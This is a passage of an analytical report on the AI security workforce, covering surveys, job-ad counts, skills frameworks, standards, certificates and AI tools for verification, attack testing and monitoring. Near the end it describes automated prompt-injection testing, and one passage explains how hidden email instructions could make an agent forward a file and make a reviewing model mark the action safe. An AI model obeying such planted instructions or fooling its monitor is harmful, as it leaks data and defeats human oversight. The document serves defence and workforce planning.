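A survey that measures only "AI skills" counts both a security analyst who uses a model to sort through alerts and an engineer who stops strangers from hijacking the company's agent, for example through prompt injection. Someone who can do one of these jobs may have no experience with the other.

ISC2 went further and asked which AI competencies security professionals need. The most common answer was using AI to detect and respond to threats.

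| Competency | Share | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| AI in threat detection and response | 42% | Using AI for defence |
| AI in threat modelling and risk assessment | 39% | Mostly using AI for defence |
| Defending AI models from attack | 35% | Securing AI |
| Securing AI connections in cloud and edge systems | 31% | Securing AI |
| AI governance and policy | 30% | Both |
| Data integrity and privacy in AI | 30% | Mostly securing AI |
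| Compliance with AI regulation | 29% | Both |

The percentages appear to refer to respondents who focused on AI skills, not to the whole sample. If that group is the 41% who named AI as a need, the share of all respondents who wanted people able to defend models is

0.41 × 0.35 ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. If everybody answered the question, the share is 35%. Either figure is below the headline 41%, but neither counts teams without this expertise, because the question was about which competencies professionals need.

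The 2026 SANS survey ranks the competencies differently, with governance, risk and compliance for AI first, followed by data security for AI, securing AI systems and threat detection with AI. The rankings may differ because this survey was later, had a larger share of managers or offered different answer options, so the two surveys do not show that employers' priorities have changed.

Even questions about attacks can mix the two kinds of work. The incident exercises in the ISACA survey cover both data leaks through a company's AI systems and phishing emails that criminals write with AI. An organisation could rehearse for phishing and still have no plan for a compromised AI agent.

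Respondents may also use technical terms loosely. In the ISC2 study, 11% said they had encountered data poisoning in the past year, and 9% said they had encountered model theft. Both figures are well above the share of practitioners who described an identifiable attack in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey. Attacks may well have become more common since then, but the ISC2 study includes no details of the incidents, so some of the reported poisoning may have been ordinary bad data.

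Part of the difficulty is that employers have not agreed on which jobs AI security involves. Poireault (October 2026), in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, reported that ISC2 had started a coalition to map careers in the field.

### Counting job advertisements

Job advertisements avoid some of the problems of opinion surveys, because an employer has to take the trouble to write an advertisement. But they don't show whom employers hire. A company may publish one advertisement for five jobs, or leave one online after giving up on filling the job.

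The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of companies founded by Cisco, found that 28.5% of the cybersecurity job advertisements it analysed in the G7 countries called for AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier (SC Media, *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags*, 2026). The consortium used data from Cornerstone and Indeed (Coker, *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*, 2026). Cornerstone sells software for managing and training staff, Indeed sells job advertising, and Cisco sells network and security products, so all three have a commercial interest in the subject.

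CyberSN, an American staffing firm, reached a very different result. It took US job listings from the data provider JobSpikr, removed duplicates and sorted the rest by the work they described, according to *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026). *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) also gives the share of listings that mentioned AI.

| | AI Workforce Consortium | CyberSN |
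|---|---|---|
| Region | G7 countries | United States |
| Period | October 2025 to March 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Share with AI, a year earlier | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| Share with AI, latest | 28.5% | 14.6% |
| All cybersecurity advertisements | Up 9.5% | Down 26.4% |

The two counts nearly agree for the earlier year and then diverge. Their periods overlap by only three months, and one covers all seven G7 countries. But the United States probably supplies a large part of the G7's job advertisements, so it would be surprising if the share doubled across the group without changing there. CyberSN also counted any mention of AI or machine learning in a job description, which should produce a higher share than counting required skills. The two counts must use quite different listings or classification methods. Until someone reconciles them, the doubling is weak evidence that employers'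 demands changed.

CyberSN counted 235,786 total job advertisements in the first nine months of 2026, down from 320,210 a year earlier, but 2025 was unusually strong. Compared with the 244,911 in 2024, the decline is about 4%.

#### AI security engineers

CyberSN's count of advertisements for AI security engineers comes closest to measuring demand for securing AI specifically. These advertisements rose by 268.3% in a year to about 2,400, which implies only about 650 the year before. They made up about 1% of all cybersecurity advertisements in 2026. Roughly 34,000 advertisements mentioned AI, about 14 times as many as sought an AI security engineer.

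The true number of posts could be lower or higher than 2,400, because job titles are an imperfect guide. Some AI security engineers may spend their time building AI tools for ordinary defence, and a company may call the person who secures its agents an application security engineer. Advertisements for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission and whose methods partly carry over to AI, fell by nearly half.

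According to SANS, Lee made a rough count and found more than 2,500 advertisements for AI and machine-learning security engineers online on 21 March 2026. This is similar to CyberSN's figure but doesn't confirm it, because CyberSN counted every advertisement that appeared over nine months, which should come to far more than the number online on one day. Lee may have included other countries, duplicates or a wider range of job titles.

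In the SANS survey, 32% of organisations had created or filled a post for an AI security engineer, and 23% had done so for a specialist in attacking AI systems. SANS describes these as shares of the organisations that were adding roles, but 28% of the same group said they had added none, so it is unclear which organisations the percentages cover.

### Are junior openings disappearing?

The consortium's figures show junior jobs growing slowly, not declining. HRO Today reports that advertisements with a junior title grew by 5.9%, those with a senior title by 65.0%, and the total by 9.5%, so the junior share fell slightly.

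The 65% probably describes a small group. If all the other advertisements had grown by 5.9%, like the junior ones, senior titles could have made up only about 6% of the total at the start:

0.06 × 65% + 0.94 × 5.9% ≈ 9.5%

If senior titles had started at 20% of the total, all other titles combined would have had to shrink by more than 4%. The growth rates provide little information about the many advertisements with neither "junior" nor "senior" in the title.

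Security professionals' survey answers are more pessimistic than these numbers. In ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), 56% of respondents said that AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year, and 12% said it had increased the need. But 53% believed AI was creating new types of entry-level role, and ISC2's summary of the survey (2026) adds that 62% did not think AI had reduced the need for foundational skills. These are opinions about the whole field, and respondents may have been repeating what they had heard about other companies.

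SANS reports that AI is reducing certain roles, led by security analysts at 32%, and that many of these have been entry-level jobs. But according to the title of its chart, the 32% refers to roles in which AI is changing the mix of tasks, which does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. Only 16% of respondents named a smaller headcount among the main effects of AI on their teams.

There is better evidence that junior work is changing. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* describes AI systems taking over repetitive work, such as sorting alerts, that newcomers used to learn from. James Lyne, the chief executive of SANS, warned that if too few people learn the foundations now, "we won't have seniors and experts later". The warning applies to AI security too, since people who protect agents need to understand permissions, logs and networks as well as models.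 Such a shortage would take years to appear, so current figures can't confirm or refute the warning.

### Budgets and hiring demands

Some of what employers call a shortage is a lack of money. In the ISC2 study, 30% of respondents attributed their skills needs to not finding people with the right skills, but 29% attributed them to not having the budget to hire enough people. Another 10% could find suitable people but not afford them. When SANS asked for the main obstacle to closing skills gaps, 36% chose budgets, 21% a lack of time and only 17% a lack of qualified candidates.

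Employers were also cutting back when they reported these needs. In the ISC2 study, 39% of organisations had hiring freezes and 24% had laid off security staff. Nearly half of organisations with at least 10,000 employees had a freeze. A company with a hiring freeze can badly need AI expertise and still have no vacancy.

Other surveys have also found tight budgets, although the trend is not uniform. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions* (2025) reports that 53% of ISACA's respondents considered their security budget too small, down from 59% in 2024. Mascellino reports that 55% of European respondents said the same in the survey's 2026 edition, but this figure cannot be compared directly with the worldwide ones.

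A shortage of people can appear in these answers as a shortage of money. If few people can do a job, employers bid against one another and pay rises. The employer with the smallest budget then drops out and reports that it cannot afford anybody.

Pay gives some evidence of scarcity. In the United States, the median advertised pay for cybersecurity jobs that called for AI skills was 14.9% above the median for all cybersecurity jobs, according to Help Net Security. Some of this premium may reflect seniority, since experienced people earn more and employers may ask them for AI skills more often. The figure also covers both kinds of AI skill. Pay in the profession as a whole was not rising sharply. In the 2025 ISC2 study, 20% of respondents had received no rise in the past year and 57% had received one of less than 10%.

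Employers' demands can also make a shortage look worse. In a Cisco survey described by SC Media, 49% of employers said hands-on experience with AI agents was hard to find in junior candidates. Such experience is scarce because agents are so new that most companies could not have offered a junior employee much practice with them before 2025.

SANS found that 55% of organisations needed at least six months to fill senior posts, which it defines as needing 10 to 15 years of experience, while 63% filled entry-level posts within three months. Nobody has ten years of experience in securing chatbots or agents, though a few researchers have studied attacks on machine learning for longer. An employer who insists on a decade in AI security may therefore wait indefinitely, but would have far more candidates by accepting good security engineers with an interest in models.

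Some employers have made their own shortages harder to fix. ISACA found that 29% of enterprises trained staff from other departments for security roles in 2025, down from 41% the year before. In the consortium's report, 36% of security leaders planned to invest in AI-powered security over the next one to two years and 25% planned to invest in people, according to HRO Today.

Hiring managers also seem less concerned about AI than their teams are. In the ISC2 study, 27% of them prioritized AI skills, slightly fewer than prioritized cloud security, while 44% of other professionals considered AI skills in demand. When the list included non-technical skills, the managers' top five were all non-technical, with problem solving first. They may believe a capable person can learn about AI on the job. They may also underestimate the problem, as the clients and managers in the study by Mink and colleagues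 did.

### From about 1% to 41%

Read narrowly, the evidence points to a small market for specialists. About 1% of American cybersecurity job advertisements are for AI security engineers. The tripling in a year shows rising demand but not necessarily a shortage, because nobody has published how long those posts stay open. If employers fill them at an ordinary pace, there may be little shortage of people with that title.

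The broadest estimate uses the 41% of respondents whose teams need AI skills. That figure includes teams that only want to use AI for defence, and nobody knows how well the respondents represent their profession. The narrower estimate of one in seven depends on an assumption about who answered the question. Multiplying any of these percentages by the size of the workforce would not give the number of missing experts.

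The data point more to many staff lacking part of the knowledge they need than to many specialist posts being unfilled. Many employers need AI security skills, but advertisements for specialists are rare, and many employers have no money to hire. In the interview studies, machine-learning staff knew little about attacks and security staff knew little about models. This fits the same pattern, though most of the studies are several years old.

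The number of vacancies also depends on how employers choose to meet their need for skills. Suppose 100 companies each need somebody who can test an agent for prompt injection. If every company hires a specialist, there are 100 vacancies. If each group of ten companies shares a consultant, there is work for ten consultants. If each company trains an engineer it already employs, there are no vacancies, although the initial need was the same.

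## Can training and AI tools make up for missing experts?

A company can train its own engineers instead of hiring new ones, but this helps only if they learn to secure AI systems. The main AI security certificates came about as late as the standards, and passing an exam is weak evidence that someone can stop an attack. AI tools can already do part of an expert's work. They are most dependable when a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, and least dependable for deciding how much risk to accept.

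### What a specialist has to know

The usual American reference is the NICE framework, NIST's catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills that cybersecurity work requires. It has work roles, which describe jobs, and competency areas, which describe what a person should learn about a subject. NIST named an AI security competency area in March 2024 but gave it only a title and a short description.

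NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) lists 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements for AI security. NIST wrote 38 of these for the area and reused 52 from elsewhere in the framework. A count doesn't show how much each statement matters, but the overlap suggests that a good security engineer already has a fair part of the foundation for AI security work.

The update also changed the area's scope. The earlier description, which CISA reproduces, covered a person's capabilities "to secure Artificial Intelligence (AI) against cyberattacks" and to keep AI adequately contained. The new one covers the capability to understand AI systems and "to use them in a secure manner". Knowing not to paste customers' records into a chatbot meets part of the new description but would have counted for little under the old one.

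The area is only meant as a foundation. In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel of the NICE team says more specific content will go into the work roles, which will treat securing AI separately from using AI for security. NIST's *Change Logs* list new roles for insider threats, industrial systems and supply-chain risk between March 2024 and April 2026, but none for AI security. The United States therefore has no official description of the AI security specialist's job, only an official list of what people in general should know about the subject.

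NIST planned to release a draft of the list for comment in late 2024 or early 2025 (NIST, 2024), but the draft did not come out until 2 June 2025, with comments due by 17 July (NIST, *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment*, 2025). NIST published the final statements on 3 December, 21 months after it named the area and five days before ETSI adopted its European standard.

Europe's older equivalent, ENISA's *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)*, dates from September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and divides cybersecurity work into 12 profiles. *Towards a unified European Cybersecurity Skills Framework* (Perrone, d'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2026) lists them all. They include an auditor, a penetration tester and an incident responder, but no AI specialist.

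An ENISA working group tried to adapt the framework without adding a profile. *Cybersecurity Skills in the Age of AI* (Praça, Capgras and colleagues, 2024) starts with the penetration tester and describes what a version "specialising in AI" would do. This person would look for weaknesses in datasets, algorithms and models, check compliance with the AI Act and data protection law, help to evaluate risks and run realistic attacks. Their tools would include Foolbox, which generates altered inputs to fool neural networks.

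The profile is the closest thing to a specialist's job description in either framework, but it is dated. Its examples of threats omit prompt injection and cover only adversarial attacks, data poisoning and model inversion (working out facts about the training data from a model's answers). It also mixes the two kinds of AI skill, since it expects the tester to use generative AI to deceive staff as well as to attack AI systems.

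ENISA is revising the framework and planned a public consultation for the end of 2026. The revision will add proficiency levels, which could help employers distinguish someone who has taken a short course from someone who can test an AI agent unaided. Perrone and colleagues compared the framework with seven others and found six structural limitations. They also cite evidence that the framework works as a common language mainly because teachers and project teams interpret it for each use. Two course providers may therefore develop quite different AI syllabuses from the same profile.

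For the bank with an AI assistant, a specialist would have to find out which documents and tools the assistant can reach, attack it through a planted document and use the logs to work out what it did. The specialist would then have to tell managers what risk remains, in terms they can act on.

### What EN 304 223 requires

ETSI puts training first among the thirteen principles of its standard. The duties apply mainly to developers, system operators and data custodians.

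| Provision | Who learns | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-1 | People in the security training programme | The programme "shall include AI security content which shall be regularly reviewed and updated", for example when substantial new threats emerge |
| 5.1.1-1.1 | The same people | Training "shall be tailored to the specific roles and responsibilities of staff members" |
| 5.1.1-2 | All staff | Organisations shall require them to "maintain awareness of the latest security threats and vulnerabilities that are AI-related", with proposed remedies where available |
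| 5.1.1-2.1 | All staff | Updates "should be communicated through multiple channels", such as bulletins and newsletters |
| 5.1.1-2.2 | Developers | Organisations shall provide "training in secure coding and system design techniques specific to AI development" |

These duties address a gap that Mink and colleagues found in company courses, which lacked training on attacks. The duties also apply to people outside the technical teams. At the bank, the branch staff who edit the assistant's documents would have to learn that a model reads those documents and that a stranger might want to change them.

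The first provision stays current because it ties the course to new threats rather than to a list from 2025. An organisation can add a lesson on a new kind of agent without waiting for ETSI to revise the standard.

However, an auditor can check much less than the wording suggests, because the provisions set no minimum hours, no review interval and no final test. The auditor can ask for the course materials, check when they were last revised and compare them with the organisation's list of roles. A company that shows its staff the same slides every year, with one new slide added, could argue that it complies. The standard also recommends independent testers with relevant technical skills but does not specify how they should prove those skills, so organisations are likely to look for a certificate.

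### What the certificates test

TechIntelPro's *ISACA Launches AAISM AI Security Certification* (2025) reports that ISACA launched its certificate for security managers, Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM), in August 2025. Candidates must already hold CISM or CISSP, two general certificates for experienced security professionals. ISACA also advises them to have some experience assessing, implementing and maintaining AI systems.

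Of the exam's 90 questions, 31% cover governance and programme management, 31% cover risk management, and 38%, or about 34 questions, cover AI technologies and controls. This last group includes privacy and ethics as well as security architecture and monitoring. ISACA lists 22 supporting tasks. Several are technical, such as designing tests for AI systems and containing an incident, while others involve writing policies, advising colleagues and checking suppliers.

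This suits the intended holder, who manages a security programme and may never attack a model personally. An employer who needs someone to test an agent for prompt injection would learn little from the certificate alone. ISACA has a separate certificate for auditors, Advanced in AI Audit, which is open to people who already hold a senior audit qualification, according to ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*. An assessment body could ask auditors for this private certificate, although it does not replace the missing standard for their competences.

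CompTIA, an American certification body, launched SecAI+ on 17 February 2026. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) also lists three certificates from GIAC, called GAIPS, GOAA and GASAE. SANS, a training organisation related to GIAC, has a course on penetration testing of AI systems, *SEC536*. The course is much closer to the practical work of attacking an agent than most of the AAISM syllabus is.

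ISC2 took longer. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reports that it added AI questions to all nine of its existing certificates in 2025, then decided that the subject needed its own certificate. In April 2026 it published guidance on where AI appears in the existing exams, according to SiliconANGLE's *ISC2 brings AI security into the heart of cybersecurity certifications* (2026). It announced the new certificate on 15 July. Casey Marks, its chief operating officer, said in Dubie's *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* (2026) that companies' security teams had significant gaps in their knowledge of prompt injection, data poisoning and model inversion.

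ISC2 stated in the announcement that the profession had no globally recognised standard for validating AI security expertise. ISACA, a competitor, had launched its certificate eleven months earlier, and CompTIA, another competitor, had launched SecAI+ five months earlier, so whether the statement is true depends heavily on what counts as "globally recognised".

#### How ISC2 chooses the questions

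ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) describes how the exam is developed. Practitioners first report what their work involves in a survey called a job task analysis. Their answers determine which tasks, skills and knowledge the exam should cover. Volunteers then write questions in workshops, and others take a pilot exam.

More than 3,000 people, including AI regulators and risk managers, had volunteered by the summer to help build ISC2's AI security certification, according to *Members at the Center of Building Our AI Security Certification* (2026). The first workshops took place that August in London, Singapore and Alexandria, Virginia. Axios reported that ISC2 would spend five months deciding what the certificate would cover and whom it was for. It might be open to AI professionals as well as security staff.

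A job task analysis suits an established occupation. If thousands of nurses report that they measure blood pressure every day, an exam for nurses should cover it. The method is riskier in a field where common practice is poor. For example, a survey of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed would have found that testing models with attacks was hardly part of the job. ISC2's volunteers are probably better informed, since they chose to take part, but the exam could still give too little weight to tasks that few employers assign yet.

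#### The lag

The next table counts calendar months from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the starting point used earlier for the standards.

| Document or certificate | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's technical specification | April 2025 | 29 |
| ISACA's AAISM | August 2025 | 33 |
| NICE statements on AI security | December 2025 | 37 |
| EN 304 223 | December 2025 | 37 |
| CompTIA's SecAI+ | February 2026 | 39 |
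| ISO/IEC 27090 | October 2026 | 47 |
| ISC2's certificate | Early 2027 (expected) | 50–52 |

Training has lagged about as much as the standards have, but for a different reason. Most of ISC2's delay came before it started work on its AI security certification. It expects to launch the certification well under a year after announcing it (Poireault, 2026, *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*), whereas a harmonised standard takes at least 97 weeks on the recommended timings. A certification body needs no national votes or Commission approval, so it could revise an exam much faster than CEN and CENELEC could revise a standard.

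It is less clear whether the bodies will use this freedom. Asked whether the AAISM exam will change as AI advances, ISACA says that its exams focus on "core knowledge that will remain relevant for the foreseeable future" and that its experts follow changes in the field. It doesn't say how often it will revise the exam. Holders must renew the certificate every three years, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*. In the three years before the certificate's launch, OpenAI released ChatGPT and its plugins, and Anthropic released computer use and the Model Context Protocol.

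ISACA has a point about core knowledge. Least privilege, signed files and good logs have stayed useful through several changes of architecture, and someone who understands them can apply them to a new kind of agent. Knowledge of particular attacks and defences goes out of date much sooner, so an employer who sees the AAISM certification on an application in 2028 will need to ask when the candidate last tested or secured a real system.

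### Toolkits for employers

Even a good certificate is of limited use if employers don't know what to ask for. ISC2 announced its Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition on 20 October 2026 to work on this problem. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, told Poireault that companies lack the resources to advertise and fill AI security jobs, and that banks and hospitals still describe these jobs very differently.

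The coalition plans toolkits that help employers describe jobs, hire and organise teams, and that help candidates see which expertise to build. It will not write standards or frameworks. Beale wanted employers, human resources managers, standards bodies and governments to take part, with a first meeting in November. He hoped the first toolkits would be ready by spring 2027, when some companies would try them, and expected that non-members would eventually be able to use them.

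Better job descriptions could ease the shortage without training anyone, because unrealistic experience requirements exclude capable security engineers. If a toolkit for writing these descriptions distinguished jobs securing AI systems from jobs using AI for cyber defence, later surveys and counts of job advertisements would also be easier to interpret.

ISC2's interests overlap with the coalition's work. Beale expects the new certificate to help define some of the roles, and an employer who uses an ISC2 toolkit may well ask for an ISC2 certificate. He also said that ISC2 did not pretend to have the only solution. On 16 November 2026, before the certificate was ready, ISC2 (2026) launched an AI Security Academy to build professionals' skills.

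### Does training make systems safer?

A certificate shows that its holder once passed an exam. To make a system safer, the holder also has to remember the material, apply it to a system that may not have existed when the examiners wrote the questions, and persuade colleagues to accept the cost of securing it.

Knowing more about AI security may not lead people to protect their systems better. Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that people who knew more about it did not restrict access to their systems more than others did. The study compared people at one point in time and did not test a course, so it can't show that training fails. But it suggests that companies should judge a course by changes in their systems rather than by staff test scores. Trained engineers also need a mandate to work on defences, and few of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had one.

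A fair test of a course would divide engineers at random into two groups, train one, and ask both to attack and then repair the same agent some months later. The untrained group is needed because models change. If engineers break an agent less often after a course than before it, the developer may have released a more resistant model in between.

Such a trial would need a fair number of people. Suppose 40% of untrained engineers can find a serious flaw in the agent and the course is meant to raise this to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

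(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94 people

A bank with eight security staff could not run this trial alone, but ISC2 could, because it has more than 265,000 members and associates and found thousands of volunteers for its exam. Its pilot exam will not answer the trial's question, because a pilot mainly tests whether the exam questions work.

### Proofs written by AI

AI tools have made the most striking progress in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a checking program rejects it if any step doesn't follow. Users need to trust the checker but not the author, which makes this work unusually suitable for a language model.

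In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first patched bugs it had found. Such work used to take specialists years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, though that was a larger task because it meant proving that the software does everything its designers specified, not just that it cannot crash in a certain way. Even so, few organisations could have afforded experts to write proofs for 123 libraries.

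Someone still has to decide what to prove. One of the results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out a class of attacks on those programs, but it does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. It also would not reveal that a program without memory errors sends a password to the wrong person.

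For AI security, the method applies to the ordinary software around a model, such as a filter on the messages that the hospital's referral agent sends. A proof could show that no message leaves without passing through the filter, whatever the model outputs. If the filter uses another model to recognise patient data, the proof would not show that it does so correctly.

No comparable proof exists that a chatbot or agent resists attack. A theorem can rule out memory errors because they have an exact definition, but harmful instructions in ordinary language have no such definition. Claude's success with software libraries therefore makes the software around a model easier to secure, but it does not fix the model's own weaknesses.

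### Automated attackers

Companies can also use AI to look for those weaknesses. An attack program can try thousands of injections overnight, which no consultant could do by hand. It also records each attempt, so a developer can repeat the successful attacks after every change.

In these tests, a failed attack takes more expertise to interpret than a successful one. If the program gets the bank's assistant to email a customer's records to a test address, anyone can see from the inbox that the attack worked. But if the program fails 10,000 times, the assistant may be secure or the program may be weak. Anthropic's results with the two versions of the Shade attacker show how misleading a weak program can be.

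People also still find attacks that programs miss, though Nasr and colleagues' evidence for this comes from a competition with hundreds of participants, not from one expert. A company that has no expert and no access to a large competition will probably find more weaknesses if it uses an automated attacker.

Shared tools also spread scarce expertise further. If ten specialists build an attack program and a thousand companies use it, each company benefits from the work of people it could never have hired. But the companies also share the program's gaps. An attacker who finds a method that the program never tries could use it against many of them, especially since some attacks work on models from different developers.

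### Who checks the tools?

People still have to judge much of what these tools produce, and how much work that takes depends on how often the tools are wrong. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, five of them caused by attacks. A monitoring program catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions. Each day it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and four or five real ones. At three minutes each, the alarms take about 50 hours to check, which is more than six people can do in an eight-hour day.

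If a better program cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day, which one person can check in five hours. Better tools can therefore replace much of the labour. But the reviewer has to recognise four or five real attacks among a hundred harmless cases, and will not see any that the program missed. Somebody has to plant test attacks from time to time to find out how many get through.

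A second AI system could check the first, but it would have to read text that an attacker may have written. An attacker could hide instructions in an email for the agent to forward a file and for the reviewing model to mark the action as safe. The reviewer is safer if it has no tools and can choose only from a fixed set of answers, but an attacker might still get it to choose the wrong one.

Under EN 304 223, developers should make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for. Where an organisation relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, it must also build, verify and maintain technical measures that support that oversight. Naming somebody to approve the tool's reports would not be enough to meet this duty. ISACA's task list for AAISM also includes human oversight of the inputs and outputs of AI systems, so the certificate's holders should expect to do this work.

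The strongest objection to relying on tools is that AI is taking over routine work that used to train newcomers, which leaves it unclear where future reviewers will come from. Kam Karaji, who directs cybersecurity at the US National Football League, told Coker (2026), in *Hiring for the AI Era*, that "you can't shortcut that development". Without it, a company may later have nobody able to notice when the tools are wrong.

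Karaji was talking about ordinary cyber defence. Securing agents is too new to have a traditional apprenticeship, but it does involve routine work, such as reading agents' logs and repeating known injections after each update. A company could have trainees do a share of this work by hand, then compare their findings with an AI tool's. This would give the trainees practice and the company an independent check on the tool. It would also take time, which some organisations in the SANS survey already reported being short of.
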